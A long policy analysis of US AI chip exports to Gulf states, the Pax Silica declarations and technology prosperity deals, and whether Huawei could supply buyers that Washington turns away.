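Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. That is 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. In October 2026, Humain announced an expansion of 84 MW for about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is 3.1 kW per chip, but some of those chips will be from Nvidia's next generation, so the figure may be a little high for a GB300.

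35,000 × 2 kW = 70 MW

35,000 × 3.1 kW = about 109 MW

Each approval therefore covers between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of 5 GW.

| Part of the Abu Dhabi campus | Chips needed to fill it | Share that 35,000 chips would fill |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 64,000 to 100,000 | 35 to 54 percent |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 320,000 to 500,000 | 7 to 11 percent |
| Full campus, 5 GW | 1.6 to 2.5 million | 1.4 to 2.2 percent |

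The comparison in the last row is a little unfair because the approval covered only one buyer. American companies are supposed to use most of the campus and would have brought in chips under their own licenses. But even the first 200 MW needs about two to three times as many chips as G42 was allowed to buy in November 2025.

The xAI site in Saudi Arabia was supposed to exceed 500 MW, but by the same arithmetic, the roughly 18,000 chips that went with it would use 36 to 56 MW.

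### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS largely replaced case-by-case licensing for the UAE with a list of approved recipients (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose other members are NATO countries and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and its commitment to preventing diversion.

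At the time, most buyers in other A:5 countries did not need a license for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user were on the new list:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
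- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud business, until 6 April 2027.

The rule does not limit how many chips a listed company can import. For G42, the ceiling of 35,000 stopped limiting new purchases, at least until April. Since then the size of the campus has depended more on money, construction, power and Nvidia's supply than on licensing.

G42 and Core42 can stay on the list after April if they "become U.S. companies". Otherwise, they must apply to remain approved. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean registering a parent company in Delaware, which might leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control, or selling a majority to American investors, which probably would not. An analyst who spoke to Fortune (2026) expected G42 to keep its access by bringing in outside capital, and possibly an American majority.

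Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Pentagon and the Energy Department, which review ordinary license applications, have no formal role. BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

Government officials had disagreed over G42's earlier licenses, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also cited reported concerns about diversion to China.

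### Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need licenses

Saudi Arabia is not in Country Group A:5, so Humain still needs licenses. Its plans may already exceed its first approval. The 18,000 chips from May 2025 and the 27,000 from October 2026 total 45,000, and the later batch includes more powerful models. Humain might not need a license in its own name for all of them, because 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). BIS may also have approved more chips without announcing it.

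Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf states. The analyst in Fortune thought Humain was looking for outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

Qatar's agreement is for tens of billions of dollars. Based on SemiAnalysis's figure for Humain's AMD equipment, $10 billion for 500 MW, $20 billion would fill roughly 1 GW, or somewhat less at the prices of newer chips. If the agreement led to actual orders of that size, it would be in the same range as Stargate UAE.

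### The security terms, and which of them are public

The full text of the July 2026 rule is public. The May 2025 agreement is known mainly from officials' statements and a short summary, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). BIS does not publish licenses, so the conditions on the November 2025 approvals are known only in outline.

| Term | What is known | Source |
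|---|---|---|
| Reporting | G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors them | Commerce statement |
| Physical and cyber security | The campus must meet "robust US security standards", which the summary does not name | Published summary |
| Customer screening | The UAE and the US will strengthen checks on who uses the computing power | Commerce press release |
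| Chinese suppliers | The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China | Reuters reporting |
| Share for American companies | Computing power reserved for hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with no official percentage | Commerce press release |
| Investment in the US | The UAE will make matching investments in American AI infrastructure | BIS press release |

*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the first of these terms from an emailed Commerce statement. *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* (Hawkins) reported that people familiar with the approvals declined to give details of the security conditions. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have built compliance programs around American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, so the conditions had some practical effect.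 Outsiders cannot tell how they compare with the Diffusion Rule's conditions, which were published in enough detail to include a ban on windows.

The July 2026 rule may have weakened these terms for G42. A license's conditions apply to the chips shipped under it, and G42 no longer needs a license for new ones. The published rule sets no data center standards or reporting duties for license-free AI chips, although the general bans on dangerous end uses and users still apply. The unpublished parts of the May 2025 agreement may include such standards or duties.

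Two other arrangements cover G42. In 2024 it signed an assurance agreement with Microsoft, which was investing $1.5 billion in the company. The UAE Embassy describes the agreement's standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI as binding. G42 is also piloting a monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture, meant to show American partners in real time who is using its American chips. The embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster. If it works as described, it would give Washington much better information than periodic reports. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the system "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably end it.

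The terms of the matching investment are also unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE "reaffirmed" the commitment but gives no amount or deadline. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, has described Gulf governments as willing to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American infrastructure. Reuters reported that the UAE had agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers. The Saudi developer DataVolt promised $20 billion for data centers in the United States, and Humain plans to install some of its chips there. No official has said that Saudi Arabia must match its domestic spending with investment in the United States.

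### The war with Iran and the state of construction

After the February 2026 strikes, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The damaged data centers were not part of the 2025 agreements, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video, with a map, naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Iran has attacked Al Dhafra Air Base, which is near the site and hosts American troops.

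Reuters did not report any damage to the campus, but six people familiar with the plans said the UAE was revising them, and four expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase was likely to continue at its current site, with more protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

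On 8 December 2026, Khazna, G42's data center company, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and other systems before full operation. That left little time to meet the 2026 target, and the 500 MW that the embassy said would come online in 2026 looks unachievable. The war does not seem to have delayed the first phase by much. It has probably affected the other 4 GW more, for which the UAE may now need several sites and a more expensive design.

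Saudi Arabia's construction is more spread out, and much of it is at an earlier stage.

| Saudi project | Planned size | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's AMD systems | 500 MW over five years | First systems running by August 2026 |
| Data centers by the contractor MIS | 250 MW, up from 50 MW | Original project continuing; work on the extra 200 MW due to start soon as of August 2026 |
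| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Construction of the first 100 MW under way by September 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | First chips due in late 2026, the rest in 2027 |

The AMD systems already serve customers in the kingdom and elsewhere, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Construction has started at Oxagon, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take half of the first 100 MW there. Humain aims for more than 6 GW in the long term and said in September that the war had not put it behind schedule, as reported in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

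Money and electricity may now limit Humain as much as licenses do. The Saudi government has been restraining its spending, and Humain has been seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centers. In November 2026, Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the larger loan pays for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 GW of computing. The smaller one buys chips for about 25 MW, which would be 8,000 to 12,500 chips at 2 to 3.1 kW each.

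## What Pax Silica and the technology prosperity deals commit governments to

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative involving about two dozen governments to secure everything an AI industry needs, from mines and power stations to models. It involves no sale, unlike the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which each cover a large number of chips for one country. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who described G42's monitoring system as voluntary. Washington has also signed separate bilateral "technology prosperity deals" with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

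None of these texts is a treaty, and no court could enforce them. A government's commitments depend on the exact wording of each text it signed and on whether any money followed.

### The declaration of December 2025

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Two papers from Washington think tanks, Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, list these seven signatories. Other accounts list more. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, adds the Netherlands and the UAE, which took part in the launch but signed later.

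The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and does not mention China. Its signers want to work together on eight parts of the supply chain: software, frontier models, networks, computing and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, logistics, minerals processing and energy. This scope is much wider than that of an American export package, whose five layers cover what a customer buys. The declaration also covers earlier stages of production, such as refining the minerals used to make chips.

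Most of its sentences begin with verbs such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The passages that come closest to a commitment are these:

| Subject | What the signers wrote | What a government could do to honor it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI technology | They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full stack | Approve more exports to other signers |
| Protecting technology | They "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" | Share information about smugglers |
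| Subsidized or dumped goods | They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" | Impose tariffs at about the same time as the others |
| Foreign investment | They intend to work on "enhancing investment security" | Screen foreign purchases of chip companies more closely |
| Networks | They "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks" | Choose a non-Chinese supplier for a cable or data center |

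The actions in the last column are only examples. The declaration does not list specific actions, and a government that took none of these would still be meeting its commitments.

The line on enforcement matters most for export controls, a term the declaration never uses. "Respective policies" means that each government enforces its own rules. A country with no controls on chipmaking equipment can therefore sign in good faith and keep selling the equipment to China. The signers did not set up a secretariat, a budget or a way to handle complaints. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, according to a Euronews report cited in Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

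This form helps Washington because a minister can usually sign a political statement without asking parliament, which let the group grow from seven parties to 24 in just over six months. A treaty with binding obligations would have taken years, and several current members would probably have stayed out.

Buyers care most about the promise of access, but it has had little visible effect on who can buy chips. Signing does not change a country's treatment under American export rules. Qatar signed in January 2026 but still needs licenses, and it had to negotiate its own agreement with the Commerce Department that November. The UAE got easier terms in July, but through a BIS rule based mainly on its military partnership with Washington. Saudi Arabia was not among the 24 parties in June, yet Humain buys American chips under the same kind of license that Qatar needs.

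The promise is weak where models are concerned. In June 2026, the month of the group's first big summit, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The order made no exception for people from Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative told the newspaper that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" and that the coalition rests on that understanding. Helberg said Washington was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that partners would not come under attack. Washington made the decision alone, and the declaration gave the other signers no right to be consulted.

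### From seven signers to 24 or 25

Sources give different totals for Pax Silica, sometimes for the same week. Putting the names in order of signature resolves most of the differences.

| When | Who signed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 12 January 2026 | Qatar | 8 |
| January 2026 | UAE | 9 |
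| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| Week of 25 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| By August 2026 | One more, by ITIF's count | 25 |

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Qatar was the eighth signatory to Pax Silica. India did not take part in the December launch, and some people there worried that the country was missing its chance to shape the group from the start. India signed in February, on the last day of the AI summit it hosted, which was sooner than Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had expected.

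The June figures are the most confusing. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties at the summit in Washington. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten from the State Department's list, and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* names them. Just before the summit, Helberg gave the Financial Times names that, together with the EU, come to nine. El Salvador is the one missing, which probably explains the difference.

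The total of 24 consists of 23 countries and the European Union. The source of the 25th is less clear. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* also gives 25, so either another government signed over the summer or some people count differently. The State Department has not kept its own figures up to date. A funding notice that closed in August still referred to 16 partners.

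A much larger group of 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity and regulation at the June summit, but many of them have never joined Pax Silica.

Europe's change of position mattered most for the supply chain. Early in 2026, Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called the EU's absence a sign of its rift with the Trump administration. The Netherlands was also absent, although the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Washington pressed Brussels for months, according to Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica*, and in June the member states' ambassadors authorized the Commission to sign, which it did on 25 June on behalf of the whole EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as strengthening Europe's "tech sovereignty", while French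 officials argued that it would weaken it.

For export controls, the Dutch signature probably matters more than the Commission's. The EU keeps a common list of sensitive goods, but national governments decide on individual licenses, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship a particular machine to China. The Netherlands had restricted exports of ASML's most advanced machines before it joined, and the declaration does not require further restrictions.

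Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. It attended the launch as a guest, as did Canada, the EU and the OECD. Neither the United States nor most other Pax Silica members have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so its signature beside theirs would have started a dispute with Beijing about Taiwan's statehood. In January 2026, the unofficial offices that Washington and Taipei use in place of embassies signed a separate joint statement on the declaration and economic security.

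In practice, the State Department treats Taiwan much like a member. Its funding notice lists Taiwan among the "priority countries and economies" for a Pax Silica project, with the word "economies" included so that Taiwan can be listed. But Taiwan has no seat when the signers negotiate a new text, even though most of the chips in question come from there.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten.

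These are the first ten parties to the original declaration. None of the governments that joined Pax Silica after February 2026 signed in San Francisco, so these ten have now agreed to somewhat more than the other members.

The new declaration is an attempt to define what the members should protect. It sets out two categories, according to the State Department release as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

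**Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities. An item counts as sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could bring a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security.

**Critical infrastructure** covers the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains and essential services rely on, such as ports, transport, communications, energy networks and logistics platforms. The test here is whether disruption, hostile control or the exposure of data could significantly harm a member's economy or services.

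These definitions are so wide that a determined official could probably apply them to most of a modern economy. An ASML machine clearly belongs in the first category, as does an engineer's knowledge of how to run it. A container terminal that ships chipmaking chemicals would belong in the second, and so might the power grid that supplies the terminal or the software that schedules its cranes.

The signers of the San Francisco declaration agreed on how to recognize sensitive items but left each government to apply that definition. Members of an established export control group go further and agree on a list of items with technical thresholds, such as a chip's processing power, which exporters can look up. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, points out that the declaration creates neither a common control list nor binding joint limits on exports to China.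 The site is hostile to the initiative, but its reading fits the State Department's description of the text.

The language on enforcement has become firmer. In December 2025 the signers understood the importance of cooperating on enforcement, and in November 2026 they called for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control". Signing this may make it harder for a government to justify ignoring smuggling through its ports. But the new text sets no minimum for what each country's policies must contain, so Singapore and Japan could both fully enforce their own rules and still treat the same shipment differently.

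The State Department said the declaration gives the group "a common baseline and a path to act on it." The baseline is the pair of definitions. The path consists of five proposed working groups, on:

1. policy frameworks that favor innovation
2. the use of AI in major industries
3. cooperation across the AI supply chain
4. "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
5. the security and resilience of AI technology

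The first two groups are about spreading AI, and only the fifth is mainly about protecting it. If the fifth group produced a list of items, or an agreement to warn one another about refused sales, Pax Silica would start to work like an export control arrangement. As of November, the groups were still a proposal, with no published members or deadlines.

### Europe's missing signatures

Open Magazine reported on 16 November that Helberg had told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would also sign the following week. There is no sign that any of them had done so by early December. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published on 25 November in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine others. An American article published on 3 December also gave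 the total as ten, although its text dates from 17 November.

EU governments had objected to the draft before the San Francisco meeting. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), they thought its definitions were vague, worried about their freedom to regulate, and disliked its use of "superintelligence".

The State Department's release follows the administration's new terminology and refers throughout to "SI supply chains", where SI stands for "superintelligence". A European government that signed would be endorsing a term with no meaning in its own law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, defines and regulates "AI systems", and most people use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human.

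The worry about regulation has more substance. The second category includes digital platforms, energy networks and communications, which the EU already regulates heavily. If the EU required an American cloud company to share data with competitors or regulators, Washington could argue that this was the "unauthorised exposure of data" that the signers had promised to prevent. The argument would have no legal force, but it would be awkward to hear from a partner during a trade dispute. The Europeans may still sign after some redrafting, since they eventually agreed to the first declaration.

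### The $250 million fund

American officials have attached large sums to Pax Silica, but these are not amounts spent. In a federal program, an agency normally announces a plan, Congress appropriates the money, the agency obligates it by signing a grant or contract, and the Treasury pays it out. A sum can stop at any of these stages.

On 23 March 2026 Helberg described an investment consortium that would include SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi. The members would have up to $1 trillion in assets under management, and the United States would contribute $250 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The American contribution would equal 0.025 percent of the $1 trillion, but that figure covers everything these investors manage, including office buildings and shares unrelated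 to AI, and nobody has promised to spend it on supply chains.

Three days later the State Department announced the Pax Silica Fund for minerals, infrastructure and factories that support semiconductor supply chains. The department said only that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" in foreign assistance, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), from the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, looked for later records but could not establish how much Congress had appropriated for the fund or how much the department had obligated or paid out.

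Congress provided some of the money before Pax Silica existed. The department says the fund draws on the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022 with $500 million over five years. If all $250 million came from there, it would use half of that program's funding, and much of the announcement would amount to a new name and new priorities for existing money.

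### Panama's cargo scheme

The fund's most detailed project is a system for checking cargo. Helberg announced it at the June summit as Pax Pass, a service for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. The department then invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", which is almost certainly the same project because it has the same features.

The US State Department's notice for bidders, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), describes how the cargo screening should work. A shipper's customs filings and cargo manifests go into a shared system, along with commercial documents such as invoices if the shipper agrees. AI software looks for anomalies and gives the shipment a risk score. Other models compare X-ray images and photographs with the declared contents to catch a crate that is too dense or holds the wrong number of items. If the goods pass, the shipper can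 be added to a register of trusted shippers and the goods can go through a customs "fast lane". A cryptographically signed log records each step so that nobody can change the record unnoticed.

The department wants this system to replace what it calls a competitor's insecure logistics platform, presumably LOGINK, the Chinese state system that many foreign ports use. Only American organizations could bid, and the department must approve all foreign participants. It expects money from outside the US government to keep the system running after a pilot of about two years.

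A log like this might provide limited help against chip smuggling. One of the project's aims includes tracking goods to "end-use deployment", but the log that the contractor must deliver covers only the trip from the freight facility to the destination port. If someone moved a server from an approved warehouse to a barred buyer a month after it arrived, the log would still show a normal delivery. It also wouldn't show a Chinese company renting the server over the internet.

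Bureaucracy Times raises questions about the scheme, including who can see the commercial data and how a company would correct an error that kept it out of the fast lane. Customs officers would still make the decisions under national law. But if the fast lane is much quicker, a bad score could seriously disadvantage a shipper even when no one has refused its cargo.

The notice offers one to three awards of at least $1 million each, up to a total of about $50 million, "pending availability of funds". Panama would not receive all of the funded work, because the US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) told bidders to plan for later countries as well. The department's official grant listing gives the expected funding as $0, which could be a blank field or a clerical error and does not prove that the money is missing.

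| | Pax Silica Fund | Panama cargo scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $250 million | Up to about $50 million, as part of the fund |
| Appropriated | Partly, through an older fund; the total is unclear | From the same older fund, if money is available |
| Awarded | No public total | No award found by 17 November 2026 |
| Paid out | No public total | None known |

Bidding closed on 20 August and the work was due to start on 30 September, so by mid-November the scheme was probably running late. In a document explaining its 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica. The strategy would help Congress judge the plans but might not show who has received any money.

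### The Philippine hub

The largest physical project is a planned industrial and data center hub in the Philippines. It has drawn large protests and would cover about 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. That is roughly 6 square miles, a little over half the size of the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

The hub fits the "supply chain security hubs" that one of the five working groups would deal with. Its size is a poor guide to how much anyone will build. Even the whole $250 million fund would cover only a small part of a site like this. At SemiAnalysis's figure for Humain's AMD equipment, $10 billion for 500 MW, it would buy the computing equipment for about 12 MW. Almost all the money would have to come from companies that decide to put factories or data centers there, and from whoever supplies the power.

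### The technology prosperity deals

Before launching Pax Silica, the United States had begun signing a different kind of agreement, the technology prosperity deal. Each deal is a memorandum with one other government on research, regulation and trade in several technologies. Britain signed the first on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Japan followed on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October, during his trip to Asia, and Sweden has signed one since.

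The British deal covers AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments planned joint research programs, more computing power for scientists, and cooperation between their AI testing institutes. The nuclear part is more concrete, in that regulators would use each other's safety work, aiming to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one. Nuclear power matters for AI because new data centers need so much electricity.

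The deals with Japan and South Korea cover a wider range, including biotechnology, 6G mobile networks and space. They also deal more directly with export packages, since both partners agreed to promote AI exports across the full stack. Both also agreed to work with Washington on enforcing each country's existing protections for sensitive technology. The Pax Silica Declaration, which both governments signed about six weeks later, has much the same line on enforcement.

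The technology prosperity deals are memoranda that mostly contain plans for officials and research agencies to work together within whatever budgets they have. They do not include the larger investment pledges announced around the same time, though people often confuse the two. American companies promised £31 billion of technology investment in Britain during the state visit, most of it from Microsoft. Japan pledged $550 billion of investment in the United States and South Korea pledged $350 billion, both as part of their tariff agreements.

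The deals are not legally binding, and the Trump administration suspended work on the British one in December 2025. Its text linked its operation to progress on a broader trade deal from May 2025, and the administration wanted Britain to move faster on trade complaints. Two of these, over food standards and a 2 percent tax on the revenues of large digital companies, had little to do with the quantum computing and reactor licensing covered by the technology deal.

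News of the suspension broke within days of Britain signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Britain still signed the San Francisco Declaration eleven months later, so it evidently kept its place in the group despite the dispute. Washington can easily suspend a deal with one country, since no other partner loses anything. Suspending a founding member from Pax Silica would be more awkward, but Washington would also have less to withhold, because the declarations promise each member so little.

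## The case for selling American AI widely, and whether buyers would otherwise choose China

Supporters of the export program, the Gulf agreements and Pax Silica mostly rely on the AI Action Plan's argument that countries will turn to China if they can't get American AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes this argument at greater length. Former Trump officials founded the institute, which largely shares the administration's aims.

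### Four steps, and what each one needs

The argument starts from the claim that countries will build AI infrastructure whatever Washington does. The America First Policy Institute thinks many governments want AI for national security and because they fear falling behind economically. It is probably right about what they want, but a buyer that Washington refuses can build on the same scale only if another supplier has about as much to sell. American export law covers almost every advanced AI chip made outside China, so that supplier would have to be Chinese.

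The institute also argues that early choices are hard to reverse. Its main example is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. Developers have built so much on CUDA that each new developer has a reason to choose Nvidia too. Its second example is the contest around 2000 between two mobile phone standards, Europe's GSM and America's CDMA. The institute considers CDMA the better product, but GSM won because more companies relied on it, and it had over 90 percent of the market by 2014.

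In a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, Matthew Rose argues that a country's choice of vendor becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". Rose handles government affairs for Snowflake, which leads one of the 33 designated consortia, so he has an interest in governments believing this. The claim could be true of some layers of the stack but not others.

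The promoters also expect export revenue to pay for American factories and engineers, and therefore research. American companies hold about half of the world chip market and make roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad, by the institute's figures, while the United States accounts for only about a fifth of demand. This part of the argument holds only if foreign sales add to total sales, and at the moment they may not. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is lowering the memory specification of its flagship chip for next year, according to the research group Epoch AI. As long as memory limits how many chips Nvidia can make, a chip sold to Riyadh may be one that a buyer in Texas doesn't get. Foreign demand could still lead suppliers to build more factories, so this part of the argument is stronger over five years than over one.

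The last step in the promoters' argument is that limits on American sales push partners toward Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and toward Chinese models. Their main example of the alternative is the Gulf, where, the Middle East Institute argues, the standards being set give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. Most of the case depends on this last step, because if a buyer that Washington turned away would only get fewer chips, or get them later, American companies would lose some sales but China wouldn't take over the market.

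Some advocates of selling American AI widely would keep or tighten export controls. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, proposed "strategic promotion" early in Trump's second term as an addition to the controls on China. The US government would finance data centers abroad, train people to use them and negotiate trade agreements that favor American suppliers, all with strong security standards. The America First Policy Institute wants stricter rules for some buyers because it worries about diversion.

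### How many chips Huawei could spare

Epoch AI has the most detailed recent estimates of Huawei's output. The last row below is in H100 equivalents.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and the average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, compared with almost 4 times for the average Nvidia chip. The combined computing power of Huawei's chips is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, it reaches only 6 percent.

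An earlier forecast by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants to keep the controls on China, reached a similar result. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, it projected that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The council meant the 800,000 figure to be very generous, but it is now Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. So Huawei made far more chips than most people expected, but its computing power stayed tiny relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia grew so fast.

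Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chip production. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign-made units before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, while another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

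Huawei can't meet demand at home either. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia, or half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

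The two Gulf approvals of November 2025, for G42 and Humain, totaled about 176,000 H100 equivalents. To replace them, Huawei would have had to export a fifth of its 2026 output. Filling the whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would take four and a half to seven years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. The argument that buyers will turn to Huawei if the US does not sell to them is therefore unrealistic for projects of this size.

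Huawei could supply small buyers more easily. In August 2026 it offered Egypt 2,008 chips, or about one in every 750 it makes this year. A hundred orders of that size would take 13 percent of its output. Beijing backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and it might well accept a slightly worse shortage at home to win over a few dozen governments. The promoters' argument that buyers would otherwise choose China is therefore weakest for the Gulf deals they cite most, and much stronger for a ministry that wants a few thousand chips.

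### Huawei's bids abroad

Huawei has been trying to make such sales since at least 2025.

| When | Buyer | What was on offer | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | Ascend chips for a national AI program | Government played it down within days |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | Older 910B chips, in the low thousands | No completed sale |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Newest chips in Huawei's own cloud | Under study, with no timeline |
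| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips, installed within 12 months | No award to Huawei known |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910C chips for a $494 million project | Nothing signed in September |
| 30 November 2026 | Any foreign customer | Ascend 950 computing, rented by cloud | Service open |

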